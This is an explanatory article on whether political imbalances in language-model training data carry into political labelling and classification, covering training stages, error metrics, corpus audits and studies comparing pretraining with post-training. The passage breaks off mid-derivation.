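# How political bias in pretraining data carries into downstream classification by large language models

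## How language models are trained and used to label political text

A large language model is a program that learns statistical patterns from a large body of text and uses them to generate or classify new text. Researchers, news organisations and social media companies use these models to label political writing by which side an article favours, whether a post supports a policy, or whether a message is hateful or false. Since at least 2023, computer scientists and political scientists have asked whether political imbalances in a model's training text carry over into its labels.

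Suppose a researcher asks a language model whether a newspaper opinion piece on climate change leans left, centre or right. Its author accepts that the planet is warming but urges Congress to reject a carbon tax, arguing that it would eliminate jobs and hurt poorer households. This position is more common among Republicans than Democrats, yet the model labels the piece "left". One possible explanation is that Democrats raise climate change more often, so the phrase appeared mostly alongside Democratic views in the training text, and the model gave more weight to the subject than to the argument. The error could also come from the wording of the request, a later stage of training, or an unclear definition of "leans left". Distinguishing between these explanations requires some knowledge of how the models are trained.

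### From raw text to a labelling tool

The first and longest stage of training is pretraining. The model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). The training procedure then adjusts the model's parameters (its internal numbers) so that the token that actually came next becomes more probable. Formally, it minimises the sum of −log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) over all positions t in the text. If "carbon tax" and "Democrats" often occur close together, that pattern helps with prediction, so training tends to preserve it, even though nobody labels the text with the party its author supports.

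*What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) describes the training stages of OLMo 3, a model whose training data outsiders can inspect. Pretraining uses about 90% of its computation on a broad, lightly filtered collection of web documents and the remaining 10% on a smaller collection of higher quality. The prediction task is the same for both. The resulting base model continues text fluently but follows instructions poorly, so its answers to political questions are less consistent than those of later versions.

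Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. For OLMo 3, it begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to predict the answers in example dialogues. Developers then use direct preference optimisation, which trains the model on pairs of answers to the same request and makes the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one. The data for these two steps comes to less than 4 gigabytes, under a thousandth of the roughly 4 terabytes in the main pretraining collection. It could still introduce political bias of its own, because the model learns from it after pretraining and it directly affects how the model responds to requests.

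Two common ways to make a pretrained model label text are fine-tuning and zero-shot classification. In fine-tuning, developers train the model further on labelled examples of the task. In *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) used about 20,700 labelled items to turn RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, into a misinformation detector. In zero-shot classification, the user gives the model an instruction but no labelled examples. According to its *Methodology*, the Media Bias Detector, a news-tracking project at the University of Pennsylvania, gives OpenAI's GPT-4o an article and asks whether it supports the Democrats or the Republicans. The project's prompt calls for a short paragraph of reasons, then a whole number from −5 (strong support for Democrats) to 5 (strong support for Republicans), with zero meaning no clear leaning. Without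 labelled examples, the label depends on the article, the wording of the prompt and whatever the model retained from training.

Researchers can also combine the two methods. *The Promises and Pitfalls of LLM Annotations in Dataset Labeling* (2025) describes a media-bias classifier fine-tuned on labels produced by large language models. The classifier outperformed all of those models by 5–9% on the Matthews correlation coefficient, a measure of agreement between predicted and correct labels. Labeling examples this way is much cheaper than paying people to do it, but any systematic slant in the models' labels becomes part of the classifier's training data.

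### What the labels record

A leaning label classifies a whole text, usually as left, centre or right. Volf and Simko (2025), in *Political Leaning and Politicalness Classification of Texts*, acknowledge that these three classes are a simplification. Moderate and extreme positions share a label, and a text may be left-wing on one issue and right-wing on another. In the American datasets they collected, "left" mostly means liberal and Democratic, and "right" mostly means conservative and Republican.

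The label "left" is also ambiguous for the carbon tax article. Under the Media Bias Detector's glossary, an article may lean Democratic merely because its topic interests Democrats more, even if it doesn't favour the party. "Left" is defensible by that definition. In its prompt, however, the project asks the model which party's viewpoints, politicians or policies the article supports, and by that test "left" is a mistake. A reader who sees the label beside a headline will probably take it in the second sense.

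Stance is a narrower label that records whether a text is for, against or neutral towards a named target. The article above is against a carbon tax, whatever its general leaning. Vallejo Vera and Driggers (2024), in *Bias in LLMs as Annotators*, asked models to label statements on immigration from Austrian party manifestos as positive, negative or neutral. Careful human readers could also disagree about how to label one of these statements, "We stand for a modern and objective immigration policy".

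Hate speech and misinformation labels, though not political in themselves, become politically important when a detector applies them more strictly to some people than to others. For example, it might catch insults against one religious group but miss similar insults against another, or flag false claims more readily when they come from one side's media. Feng and colleagues therefore broke down their results by the group under attack and by the source of the claim.

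### Who uses the models, and why

Political scientists have long had more text than they can read. They now use machines to label material such as speeches, party platforms, social media posts and legislative records, or to place it on ideological scales, according to *LLMs4All* (2025), a review of language models across academic disciplines. Researchers can hardly code thousands of articles by hand, and the older method of counting keywords misses context. In *The Media Bias Detector*, Haider, Tohidi and colleagues (2026) labelled more than 140,000 articles published in 2024 by ten news outlets read in the United States, and the project now follows 21 outlets.

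In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) reviewed 93 papers on using language models to label text in social science. Of these, 85 recommended the practice, at least under some conditions, but 48 of those 85 did not address validating the model. The team then repeated 37 labelling tasks with 18 models and used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses. The labels led to a wrong statistical conclusion for about 31% of the hypotheses with the strongest models tested, and for about half with the smallest. Newer models may well do better. The risk depended heavily on the task, ranging from 5% for detecting humour to more than 65% for classifying ideology under some configurations, so political labelling was among the riskiest uses.

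News readers see such labels on aggregators such as AllSides and Ground News, which show coverage from different political sides together. Both sites are adding AI to their features, according to *Media Bias Detector* (2025), an earlier paper on the Pennsylvania tool.

Social media platforms label content on a far larger scale. Meta (2026) announced in March that it would deploy more advanced AI to enforce its content rules and rely less on outside contractors. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) reported that the new tools build on large language models. The News International's *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported that Meta aims to hand over more than 90% of review for some content formats by the end of the year. Meta expects fewer mistaken removals and coverage of languages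 spoken by 98% of people online. Its announcement focuses on scams and other severe violations rather than political argument. However, *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026), from the Oversight Board, the independent body that reviews Meta's moderation decisions, lists inherent bias and difficulty with sarcasm and coded language among the known risks.

Meta employees told the Guardian in November that the systems often take down posts that should stay up (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*). Meta replied that in its latest tests the systems made 13% fewer mistakes than human reviewers, and called claims of enforcement by political affiliation baseless. The 13% figure does not settle whether enforcement is politically biased, because a system can make fewer mistakes than people overall and still make most of them on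 posts from one political side.

### Counting errors on each side

Researchers check where a model makes mistakes by comparing its labels with human reference labels and counting the results separately for each political side. The counts below come from an invented test on 300 articles.

| Human reference label | Model: left | Model: centre | Model: right | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Left | 60 | 35 | 5 | 100 |
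| Centre | 10 | 80 | 10 | 100 |
| Right | 5 | 20 | 75 | 100 |

Accuracy, the share of all labels that match, is 215 out of 300, or 72%. Precision for "left", the share of the model's "left" labels that are correct, is 60 out of 75, or 0.80. Recall for "left", the share of truly left-leaning articles that the model found, is 60 out of 100, or 0.60. F1 combines precision P and recall R as 2PR/(P + R). It is 0.69 for "left" and drops sharply if either P or R is low. For "right", precision is 0.83, recall 0.75 and F1 0.79. Papers often report macro-F1, the plain average of F1 over all labels, which hides such differences between left and right.

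Real classifiers produce similar gaps. Ceron and colleagues combined two recent open models, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5, and tested them on 2,923 American news articles with human labels. Precision was similar for left-leaning (0.83) and right-leaning (0.80) articles, but recall was lower for left-leaning articles (0.59) than for right-leaning ones (0.75). The models often mistook left-leaning articles for neutral. This is the reverse of the error in the carbon tax case, where a right-leaning article is labeled left, so a model's general reputation may not predict the direction of its errors.

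Errors in the reference labels carry over into all these measures. When two people labelled web documents for Ceron and colleagues, their agreement beyond chance (Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect) ranged from 0.89 on environmental protection to 0.48 on restrictive financial policy. Haider and colleagues see no objective standard for bias in news on contentious issues. They cannot rule out that GPT-4o and their human raters are both biased, and if the two share a bias, the model's biased labels will be counted as correct.

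Many datasets label the publisher rather than the article. In five of the seven news collections with AllSides ratings that Volf and Simko gathered, each article takes its publisher's rating. They cite other researchers' finding that article and publisher ratings differ in only about 3% of cases, which they consider acceptable. It probably is for most purposes, but an article against a carbon tax in a left-rated newspaper would be one of those cases, and a model that labeled it "left" would be marked correct.

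### Four things that go by the name of political bias

*Quantifying Generative Media Bias with a Corpus of Real-world and Generated News* (2024) defines political bias as a predisposition towards an ideology, party or policy, which would suit a newspaper or a voter as well as a program. Ceron and colleagues prefer "stance" for the opinions in a model's output, because people often hear "bias" as something that needs correcting. In work on labelling, the word covers at least four different things:

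- Data skew: an imbalance in a corpus between text that favours one political side and text that favours the other.
- Topic-party association: a learned link between a topic and a party that holds whatever the text says about the topic.
- Expressed leaning: the political position a model takes when someone asks it for opinions.
- Unequal error: mistakes in labelling that fall more often, or in a different direction, on one political side.

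Overall political skew and topic-party association can occur separately in a corpus. If a corpus has three left-leaning texts for every right-leaning one on climate, crime and every other topic, it is skewed, but knowing a text's topic doesn't help predict its side, because the probability that it leans left is always 0.75. A corpus with 1,000 texts from each side has no overall skew. But if 800 of the left-leaning texts are about climate and 200 about crime, with the proportions reversed on the right, a text on climate has an 80% chance of leaning left, and a model could well learn a topic-party association from the corpus.

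A model pretrained on politically skewed data may not express a political leaning, because developers can post-train it to decline political questions. It may also recognise articles from both sides equally well if it is fine-tuned on plenty of labelled examples from each.

A model can associate topics with parties even when its opinions are balanced. It might link climate with Democrats and crime with Republicans while its answers on policy split evenly between the parties. Its error rates can also be equal for both sides. Suppose a test contains 100 articles from each side, and the model mislabels only ten conservative articles on climate as "left" and ten progressive articles on crime as "right". Recall is 0.90 for both sides, but the errors all affect people who write about a topic the model links with the other party. An audit that only compares left with right would miss this pattern.

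A model that supports a carbon tax whenever asked may still sort articles for and against the tax perfectly, as a committed Democrat could. Conversely, a model with no detectable opinions may misclassify text that uses a style of irony common on one side's forums, and so make more errors on that side's text.

### The claim in five premises

The claim that political bias passes from pretraining data into labels joins several of these things into a causal chain. Spelled out, it has five premises:

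1. Pretraining data favours one political side and ties particular topics to particular parties.
2. Training stores these patterns in the model.
3. The model uses them when it labels a text, even where the argument of the text points the other way.
4. The resulting errors fall unequally on the two sides.
5. The cause lies in pretraining, and not in post-training, the prompt or the human reference labels.

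Any one of these can fail by itself. Ceron and colleagues found more left-leaning than right-leaning documents in every corpus they sampled, but that doesn't show that topics belong to parties, and both sides discussed some of the same subjects, including climate protection. Training may also store more than the crude link between topic and party. A corpus that contains conservative editorials on climate also contains the arguments that mark them as conservative, and the model may learn those arguments too.

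What a model learned in training may also have no effect on a given label. Vallejo Vera and Driggers argue that it does, because training relates words to the words around them. A party that often appears in a certain context becomes linked to it, and the party's name then influences the label. *Media Bias Detector* likewise attributes GPT-4o's tendency to link topics with parties to its training data. Only an experiment can show whether such a link outweighs a clear argument in the text. Even if it does, the errors may cancel out between the sides, as in the example of climate and crime.

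The cause of the bias is the hardest part to identify. The post-training data for OLMo 3 leans further left than its pretraining data, and Ceron and colleagues acknowledge that the correlations they report between data and model opinions do not establish causation. A prompt about which party an article supports could also push a doubtful case to one side if it offers two parties as answers before it mentions "neither". A classifier fine-tuned on publisher ratings could learn to label everything from a left-rated newspaper as left-leaning. The carbon tax article might be labeled "left" in all of these cases, but the remedy would differ. A new prompt takes an afternoon to write and test, whereas changing the pretraining corpus means training the model again from the start.

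## What political content training data contains, and how closely models follow it

Few developers publish the text they train on, so researchers can test the first premise, about the content of pretraining data, on only a handful of models. Ceron and colleagues chose OLMo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia, whose mostly English training data do not overlap. They estimated how much left-leaning and right-leaning text each model's training data contains, then compared the positions in that text with those in the models' answers to questions. The first version of their study, which used OLMo 2 instead of OLMo 3, had similar results.

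### Counting left-leaning and right-leaning documents

OLMo 2's main pretraining collection, Dolma, is 22.4 terabytes. The researchers could not classify all of it, so they drew random samples, mostly of 200,000 documents per collection, and left out collections of program code. They used reservoir sampling, which gives every document the same chance of selection in a single pass, without needing to know the collection's length. A sample of 100,000 documents from Dolma contained 4.1% left-leaning and 1.5% right-leaning text, and a sample of 200,000 contained 4.3% and 1.6%. Sampling error is therefore small, and mistakes by the classifier matter far more.

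The current classifier combines the two language models introduced earlier, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5, and often mislabels left-leaning articles as neutral. If one model labels an article left or right and the other labels it neutral, the classifier uses the left or right label. If one chooses left and the other right, it uses Gemma's label. Each model alone found only half of the left-leaning test articles, and combining them improved recall for both left- and right-leaning articles.

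With this classifier, Ceron and colleagues found that on average 5.4% of pretraining documents lean left or right, compared with 2.46% of post-training documents. The four pretraining collections contain 1.66 to 2.55 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one, so 62–72% of their political documents lean left. The imbalance is larger in the post-training data, with ratios of 6.29 (86% left-leaning) for the supervised fine-tuning data and 4.47 (82%) for the preference data.

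The counts below come from the first version of the study, which used OLMo 2 and an older classifier, Llama 3.1.

| Collection | Used for | Documents sampled | Left | Right | Left per right |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Dolma | OLMo 2, main pretraining | 299,915 | 12,790 (4.3%) | 4,644 (1.5%) | 2.8 |
| Dolmino | OLMo 2, end of pretraining | 200,000 | 10,537 (5.3%) | 3,374 (1.7%) | 3.1 |
| RefinedWeb | Falcon 2, pretraining | 200,000 | 6,089 (3.0%) | 2,676 (1.3%) | 2.3 |
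| The Pile | Pythia, pretraining | 200,000 | 7,807 (3.9%) | 3,060 (1.5%) | 2.6 |
| SFT mix | OLMo 2, supervised fine-tuning | 193,447 | 2,863 (1.5%) | 242 (0.1%) | 11.8 |
| DPO mix | OLMo 2, preference training | 313,609 | 5,792 (1.8%) | 920 (0.3%) | 6.3 |

These ratios depend on how the classifier treats neutral documents, which make up about 95% of each pretraining collection. Llama 3.1 labelled 14.1% of neutral news articles left and 5.5% right. If it made errors in that proportion on a corpus with no political text, the corpus would appear to contain about 2.6 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one, which is close to the figures for pretraining data in the table. The error rate must be far lower on recipes and product pages than on news, or the classifier would have found much more political text, but errors on neutral documents could still explain some of the measured imbalance.

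The newer pair of models errs more evenly between left and right. Its precision and recall imply that it wrongly labelled about 140 of the test articles left and about 120 right. Because these numbers are similar, false labels would pull the measured left-to-right ratio towards one, as would the left-leaning documents the pair misses. If it performs on web pages as it does on news, the current ratios of 1.66 to 2.55 are too low.

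Ceron and colleagues also made an estimate that relies less on the classifier. They matched the web addresses of documents to 94 news outlets, and counted an outlet as left-leaning if people had labelled more of its articles left than right. Left-leaning outlets supplied 80–86% of the matched documents in the three pretraining collections that record addresses. The estimate still depends partly on the classifier, because it covers only documents that the classifier had already marked left or right. Also, 74 of the 94 outlets (79%) counted as left-leaning to begin with.

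A harder problem is how "left-leaning" is defined. The people who labelled the test articles were told to consider which issues an article covered, since some issues attract more attention from one side. A classifier that agrees with them may therefore count a neutral report on affordable housing as left-leaning because of its subject. To that extent, the ratios measure what people write about as well as which side they take.

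### Topics and positions

Ceron and colleagues grouped political documents by topic and compared the twenty most common topics on the left with the twenty most common on the right. Many appeared on both lists, including the workings of the federal government, relations with China and climate protection. The topics found mainly on the left were the rights of racial and LGBTQ minorities, gender equality, renewable energy, affordable housing, the representation of women and people of colour in the media, and Californian agriculture. Those found mainly on the right were taxation, markets, net neutrality, Christianity, gun laws, law enforcement and legal questions about abortion.

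A topic can appear on both lists and still be much more common on one side, so the model in the carbon tax example may still be treating climate as a Democratic subject, even though climate is on both lists. The counts of positions taken on each issue are more informative. For eight policy issues, the researchers had a language model decide whether a document supported, opposed or took no position on the policy. Its precision averaged about 0.78 on a test set labelled by people. The table gives support as a share of the documents that took a position, calculated from the published counts for two OLMo 2 collections.

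| Policy issue | Side that support counts for | Dolma | SFT mix |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Expanded environmental protection | Left | 80% | 97% |
| Liberal society (civil rights, gender equality) | Left | 79% | 97% |
| Expanded social welfare state | Left | 77% | 92% |
| Open foreign policy | Left | 62% | 86% |
| Law and order | Right | 42% | 31% |
| Restrictive migration policy | Right | 41% | 16% |
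| Liberal economic policy (free markets, deregulation) | Right | 24% | 29% |
| Restrictive financial policy (budget cuts, less debt) | Right | 22% | 23% |

The left-wing position is more common on all eight issues. In Dolma, four out of five texts that take a position on environmental protection support it, so a model trained on Dolma could usually predict the position from the topic alone. The association between topic and position is weaker for migration and for law and order, where opinion in the data is closer to evenly split. The OLMo 3 collections lean the same way. Their supervised fine-tuning data lean significantly more strongly than the pretraining data on five of the eight issues, and their preference data do so on three.

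The two sides also argue differently about the topics they share. In the first version of the study, Ceron and colleagues had GPT-5 summarise groups of documents on the same subject. Right-leaning documents on climate stressed economic stability, national sovereignty and doubts about rapid regulation, while left-leaning ones stressed urgency and scientific authority. The documents also came from different kinds of sources. Among the most frequent websites in Dolma, established news outlets supplied 11% of the left-leaning documents and 7% of the right-leaning ones, while blogs supplied 12% and 17%. The Guardian and HuffPost were the largest left-leaning sources. On the right, online communities such as FreeRepublic were a larger source than traditional conservative newspapers.

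The left lean in training data is better established for social issues than for economic ones. *From Data to Model in Bias* (2026) examined 15 topics in C4, a web corpus that Google used to train T5 and PaLM, using a language model to annotate the texts from the standpoint of several personas. It found a strong progressive lean on gender equality, LGBTQ rights and abortion rights, but a fairly balanced distribution on economic topics. In Dolma, by contrast, documents that oppose free-market policy outnumber supporting ones by about three to one. The analyses of the two corpora also used different issue definitions and annotation methods.

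### Comparing the models with their data

Ceron and colleagues then questioned the models on the same eight issues and converted the answers into a score for each issue, running from opposition to support. Because base models follow instructions poorly, their scores are weaker and less certain. Overall, the models favoured welfare, environmental protection, an open foreign policy and a liberal society, and opposed free-market economics, budget cuts and limits on migration. Pythia, however, tended slightly to support limits on migration, and it was the only model to take a strong position on law and order.

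The researchers compared each model with its training data by Pearson correlation. For scores x and y on the same issues, this is

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √[Σ(x − x̄)² · Σ(y − ȳ)²],

where x̄ and ȳ are the averages. It equals 1 when the scores rise and fall together in exact proportion. OLMo 3's base model correlates at 0.92 with its main pretraining collection and at 0.91 with the smaller one from the end of pretraining. After supervised fine-tuning, the correlation with the fine-tuning data is 0.96. It is 0.93 between the preference data and both the model trained on them and the final version. Falcon 2 reaches 0.88 with RefinedWeb, and Pythia 0.66 with the Pile. The average of the seven figures is 0.88.

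Each correlation is based on only eight points, one per issue, so r must exceed about 0.71 to differ significantly from zero at the 5% level. Pythia's does not. Many of its answers were invalid, and the 95% confidence interval for its correlation is −0.09 to 0.93. The interval for the correlation between OLMo 3's base model and the smaller collection is also wide, at 0.59 to 0.98, so the rise from 0.91 to 0.96 after supervised fine-tuning could easily be due to chance.

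The way the issues are coded creates a less obvious problem. Support is the left-wing position on four issues and the right-wing position on the other four. Any two sources that lean left will score high on the first four and low on the last four, which alone produces a strong correlation. An invented example with four issues shows how misleading this correlation can be.

| Issue | Corpus: support | Model: support | Corpus: left-wing share | Model: left-wing share |
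|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Climate rules | 90% | 80% | 90% | 80% |
| Welfare spending | 80% | 90% | 80% | 90% |
| Migration limits | 20% | 10% | 80% | 90% |
| Tax cuts | 10% | 20% | 90% | 80% |

The correlation between the two columns of support is 0.96, but this reflects only that both sources lean left. The corpus leans furthest left where the model leans least left, so the correlation between the two columns of left-wing shares is −1.

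The same thing happens with real data. The shares of support for Dolma and the SFT mix in the earlier table correlate at 0.93. When every issue is recoded so that a higher number means further left, the correlation falls to 0.45, which is not significant with only eight issues. This comparison is between two sets of documents rather than a model and its data, but the correlations for models use the same eight issues and the original coding, so they could shrink too.

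The remaining evidence is that the data and the models agree in direction on eight issues, along with some suggestive details, such as the weak positions on law and order in most of the data and most of the models. Opinions on these issues tend to go together, so a single general lean to the left would produce most of the agreement. The agreement is therefore weaker evidence than eight independent matches, which would happen by chance only once in 256 tries if each were as likely as a coin toss.

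The correlations also cannot show that a model follows its own training data in particular. The pretraining collections correlate with one another at 0.96 on average, and RefinedWeb and the Pile correlate at 0.997. Falcon 2 would therefore match the Pile, which its developers did not use, about as well as it matches RefinedWeb. Finally, language models labelled the documents. If they labelled ambiguous text in line with opinions that most current models share, that would also make the scores for data and models resemble each other.

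### Court cases and state media

Some of these weaknesses are smaller in *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?* (Xu, Santosh and colleagues, 2025), which covers more issues. The study used 32 US Supreme Court cases on subjects such as abortion, voting rights and the death penalty, and searched five public corpora by keyword for each case. A search of Dolma for "lethal injection", "capital punishment" and the names of the parties, for instance, found 206 documents relevant to Baze v. Rees, a 2008 case on methods of execution. The researchers used Llama 3 70B to rate how strongly each document supported the Court's decision, on a scale from 1 to 5. They also put each case to eight models 30 times, using six wordings.

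The only models in the study known to have trained on exactly the corpus examined were two versions of the original OLMo, whose correlations with Dolma were 0.57 and 0.63. These correlations are lower than those for the eight policy issues but are based on four times as many data points. Xu and colleagues also surveyed 1,500 to 2,158 Americans on each case, a comparison the later study lacks. If the correlations reflected only a shared lean to the left, the models should have matched Democratic respondents about as well as they matched the corpora. GPT-4o and both OLMo models matched Dolma significantly more closely than they matched any group of respondents. However, Llama 3 70B's correlation with its presumed training corpus (0.53) did not differ significantly from its correlation with Democrats (0.48).

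The ratings are open to some doubt because Llama 3 70B both rated the documents and was one of the models tested. Its ratings had a rank correlation of 0.68 with human ratings on 80 documents, which is good but doesn't rule out a consistent slant. Most of the models also correlated with corpora that their developers may not have trained them on. This could be because web corpora are similar to each other, or because Llama 3 70B has political leanings similar to those of the other models.

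Only changing the training data can show that the data are the cause. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) did this with news from China in *State media control influences large language models*. They first searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, a public training corpus, for long passages shared with articles that the government had scripted or promoted. More than 3.1 million documents (1.64%) matched, about 41 times the number from Chinese-language Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders and institutions, the share was 3% to 24%, depending on the keyword. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news websites, so most of the material reached the corpus through other sites that repeated it.

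The team then continued pretraining Llama 2 13B, which had seen little Chinese in its original data, on one of three kinds of Chinese text: scripted news, other state-controlled news on the same topics and dates, or random web documents. Afterwards they gave each version the same kind of post-training in English. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model answered questions in Chinese more favourably to the Chinese government than the original did almost 80% of the time. The other two kinds of text had a smaller effect in the same direction. Since topic and date were matched, the difference in effect between scripted and unscripted news must come from how the articles were written.

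This is good evidence that pretraining text can change the political content of answers, and that the change can survive later post-training. But the exposure was concentrated, and a few thousand articles probably affect a model trained on little Chinese more than one trained on millions of documents on the same subject. The experiment also did not involve left and right in American politics, although Feng and colleagues did train a model on partisan American text. For commercial systems, the evidence is again correlational. Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of US-based LLMs* describes a repeat of the team's international audit with GPT-5.5, covering 38 countries. The less free a country's media, the more often answers in its language favoured those in power, compared with answers in English.

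### Whether the lean comes from pretraining or post-training

OLMo 3's base model already takes the same side as its post-trained versions, though more weakly. Ceron and colleagues infer that the match between data and model is largely in place by the end of pretraining. An influential earlier study, *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023), seems to contradict them. It tested nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs on OpinionQA, its collection of 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research surveys.

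For each question, they compared the probabilities a model gave to the answers with the answers of a group of Americans. Their measure is 1 − W/(N − 1), averaged over questions, where N is the number of answer options and W is the Wasserstein distance, the average number of steps along the scale the model's answers would have to move to match the group's. If everyone in a group chooses the first of four options and the model always chooses the second, the score is 1 − 1/3, or 0.67. If the model always chooses the fourth, the score is 0.

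On a measure of how closely its answers matched each group's opinions, OpenAI's base model davinci scored 0.773 for conservatives, 0.792 for moderates and 0.774 for liberals. After training on human feedback, text-davinci-003 scored 0.683, 0.705 and 0.721. All three scores fell, but they fell least for liberals, whom the model now matched best. Santurkar and colleagues found that text-davinci-003 often put more than 99% of the probability on a single answer, such as approval of Joe Biden, where real groups are divided. AI21's feedback-trained model, however, still matched moderates best, much like a base model.

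All four base models fitted moderates best, but a base model that spreads its probability fairly evenly over the answers will also look moderate on this measure, whatever it has learned about politics. The models' scores for conservatives were at most 0.014 higher than their scores for liberals, and davinci's score for conservatives was 0.001 lower. Later accounts have overstated these results. Stanford HAI's *Assessing Political Bias in Language Models* (2023), a summary from the university where most of the team worked, described models trained only on internet text as biased towards conservative views, among others.

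The two studies also measure political lean differently. Ceron and colleagues count a model as left-leaning on the environment if it supports more protection than it opposes, while OpinionQA compares the model's answers with those of the American public. A model that supports a protective policy 60% of the time leans left by the first standard, but it is slightly to the right of the public if 65% of Americans support that policy. Both findings could therefore hold for the same model, and the studies also tested models several years apart.

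Base models are also difficult to question. *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs* (2025) reports that the base versions of Llama 3.1 and OLMo gave no yes-or-no answers to political questions unless the prompt included examples. With examples, instruction tuning had a small or moderate effect on most questions but reversed the lean on a few, including one about stay-at-home parenting. Even post-trained models can change their answer when "agree or disagree" becomes "disagree or agree", and *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties* (2026) cites three independent studies of this weakness. A weak score from a base model may therefore mean either that the model has no lean or that the question didn't reveal it.

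Another result often taken as evidence for the role of post-training concerns reward models, which score possible answers so that training can favour the better ones. In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) trained reward models to prefer true statements to false ones, using four datasets, from scientific facts to common sense, and three sizes of Pythia. They then scored 13,855 pairs of left-leaning and right-leaning statements on the same topics. The left-leaning statements scored higher on average in eleven of the twelve combinations of dataset and model size. The gap was widest on subjects such as climate, energy and labour unions, and small or reversed on taxes and the death penalty.

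Political content in the truthfulness data cannot explain the left lean. It made up about 2% of one dataset and under 1% of the others, and the researchers removed what they found. Writing style doesn't explain most of the lean either. A simple model based on three-word sequences reproduced the pattern only for the dataset of facts written by language models. The lean could instead come from Pythia's pretraining on the Pile, where Fulay and colleagues suggest that models may pick up the political side of some topics. Training on truth would then only bring it out. Some left-leaning statements on climate may also be closer to the scientific consensus, and a model rewarded for truth should prefer them.

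*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) adds to the evidence that pretraining is a source of bias. Reward models built on Llama differ systematically from those built on Gemma in the values they favour, and the differences persisted when the researchers trained their own reward models using the same source and amount of data. The left lean that Fulay and colleagues found in a reward model is therefore compatible with a base model that already leaned left, even though reward models are used in post-training.

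A study of international politics gives better evidence that post-training can create a bias by itself. In *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, Bladon and Bent (2026) compared the base and chat versions of seven open models. They asked which of two countries had acted more justifiably in a conflict, swapping the countries' roles and the order of their names. Six of the seven base models were close to neutral. The base version of Qwen 2.5, from the Chinese company Alibaba, had no significant preference, but the chat version favoured China by odds of about 18 to one. In six of the seven families, the chat version shifted in the direction associated with the developer's country, though some shifts were small and the pattern could be chance with so few families. Bladon and Bent acknowledge that the base models may have preferences that their questions did not reveal.

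A developer or government may have reason to deliberately shape a model's preference between countries, so the result may not carry over to left and right. *Deep and shallow biases in language models* (2026), which covers biases more generally, distinguishes a "deep" bias, mostly set during pretraining, from a "shallow" bias that keeps growing afterwards. Total bias rose from 35.8% after supervised fine-tuning to 46.2% after preference optimisation and 51.5% after a further round of reinforcement learning. For political positions, the more lopsided post-training data and the stronger answers of the post-trained OLMo 3 models suggest that pretraining similarly sets the direction and post-training adds strength.

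Comparing a base model with its post-trained version cannot fully separate the effects of pretraining and post-training, and researchers may sometimes be comparing the wrong models. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026) found that the weights of a post-trained OLMo 2 model closely resembled those from the end of its pretraining, but had almost no similarity to those of the published base model. Post-training had probably started from a different version.

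A stronger design is to swap post-training data between base models. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) did this for cognitive biases, which are systematic errors of judgement. The researchers fine-tuned OLMo and T5 on each other's instruction data and found that the resulting models grouped mainly by pretraining rather than by instruction data, as did versions of Llama 2 and Mistral. A political version would need base models with clearly different political leans, which are hard to find because today's web corpora are so similar.

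## How a topic becomes linked to a party inside a model

Political parties differ in what they talk about as well as in what they want. In *Issue Ownership in Presidential Elections* (1996), John Petrocik argued that American voters trust each party to handle certain problems better, such as social welfare for the Democrats and crime or defence for the Republicans. Political scientists call this issue ownership, and candidates therefore try to focus a campaign on their own party's issues. *The Associative Dimension of Issue Ownership* (Walgrave, Lefevere and Tresch, 2012) separated trust from association. Voters may think of a green party whenever someone mentions the environment, whether or not they trust it to handle the issue best. The link between a topic and a party in a language model is closer to association than to trust.

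If candidates mostly discuss their own issues, topic words will help predict party even in a representative sample of political text. Biessmann (2016), in *Automating Political Bias Prediction*, trained a simple classifier using only word counts from speeches in the German parliament. It identified the speaker's party, out of five, for 63% of the speeches it had not seen, while always guessing the largest party would have been right for 31%.

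Such links can fail on text from another source. On single sentences from party manifestos, the same classifier was right only 31% of the time, partly because the sentences were short. A version trained on speeches from the next parliament assigned every section of the Green Party's manifesto to one of the governing parties. Biessmann suggests that those parties had taken over Green policies, for instance on renewable energy. The governing parties also gave more than two thirds of the speeches, which could bias a classifier towards them regardless of topic.

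### From co-occurrence to a direction

A language model has no list of topics and parties. It represents text as vectors, which are long lists of numbers, and whatever it learns about parties has to take that form. As the model reads a passage, its layers combine the vectors of the tokens so far into a single vector, h. Every possible next token v also has a vector of its own, u_v, and the model's probability for v is

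p(v | text so far) = exp(u_v · h) / Σ_w exp(u_w · h),

where the sum runs over all possible tokens w. The dot product u_v · h is large when the two vectors point in similar directions, so a token becomes more probable as h turns towards its vector.

These numbers start out random. Suppose the training text contains many sentences that begin "The climate bill was introduced by", and that the next word is "Democrats" three times out of four and "Republicans" otherwise. If the model ignores the topic and gives each word a probability of 50%, its average loss, −log p, is 0.69. If it gives "Democrats" 75% and "Republicans" 25%, the loss falls to 0.56. Since training lowers the loss, it favours a model that uses the topic to predict the party.

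Each example changes the parameters so that h moves towards the vector of the word that actually came next, and away from the average of the words the model expected. The less probable the model thought the word was, the stronger the push. "Democrats" comes up more often, so at first h moves mainly in that direction. At probabilities of 75% and 25% the pushes balance, because the rarer word now has three times the force. At that point

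(u_Democrats − u_Republicans) · h = ln 3 ≈ 1.1.

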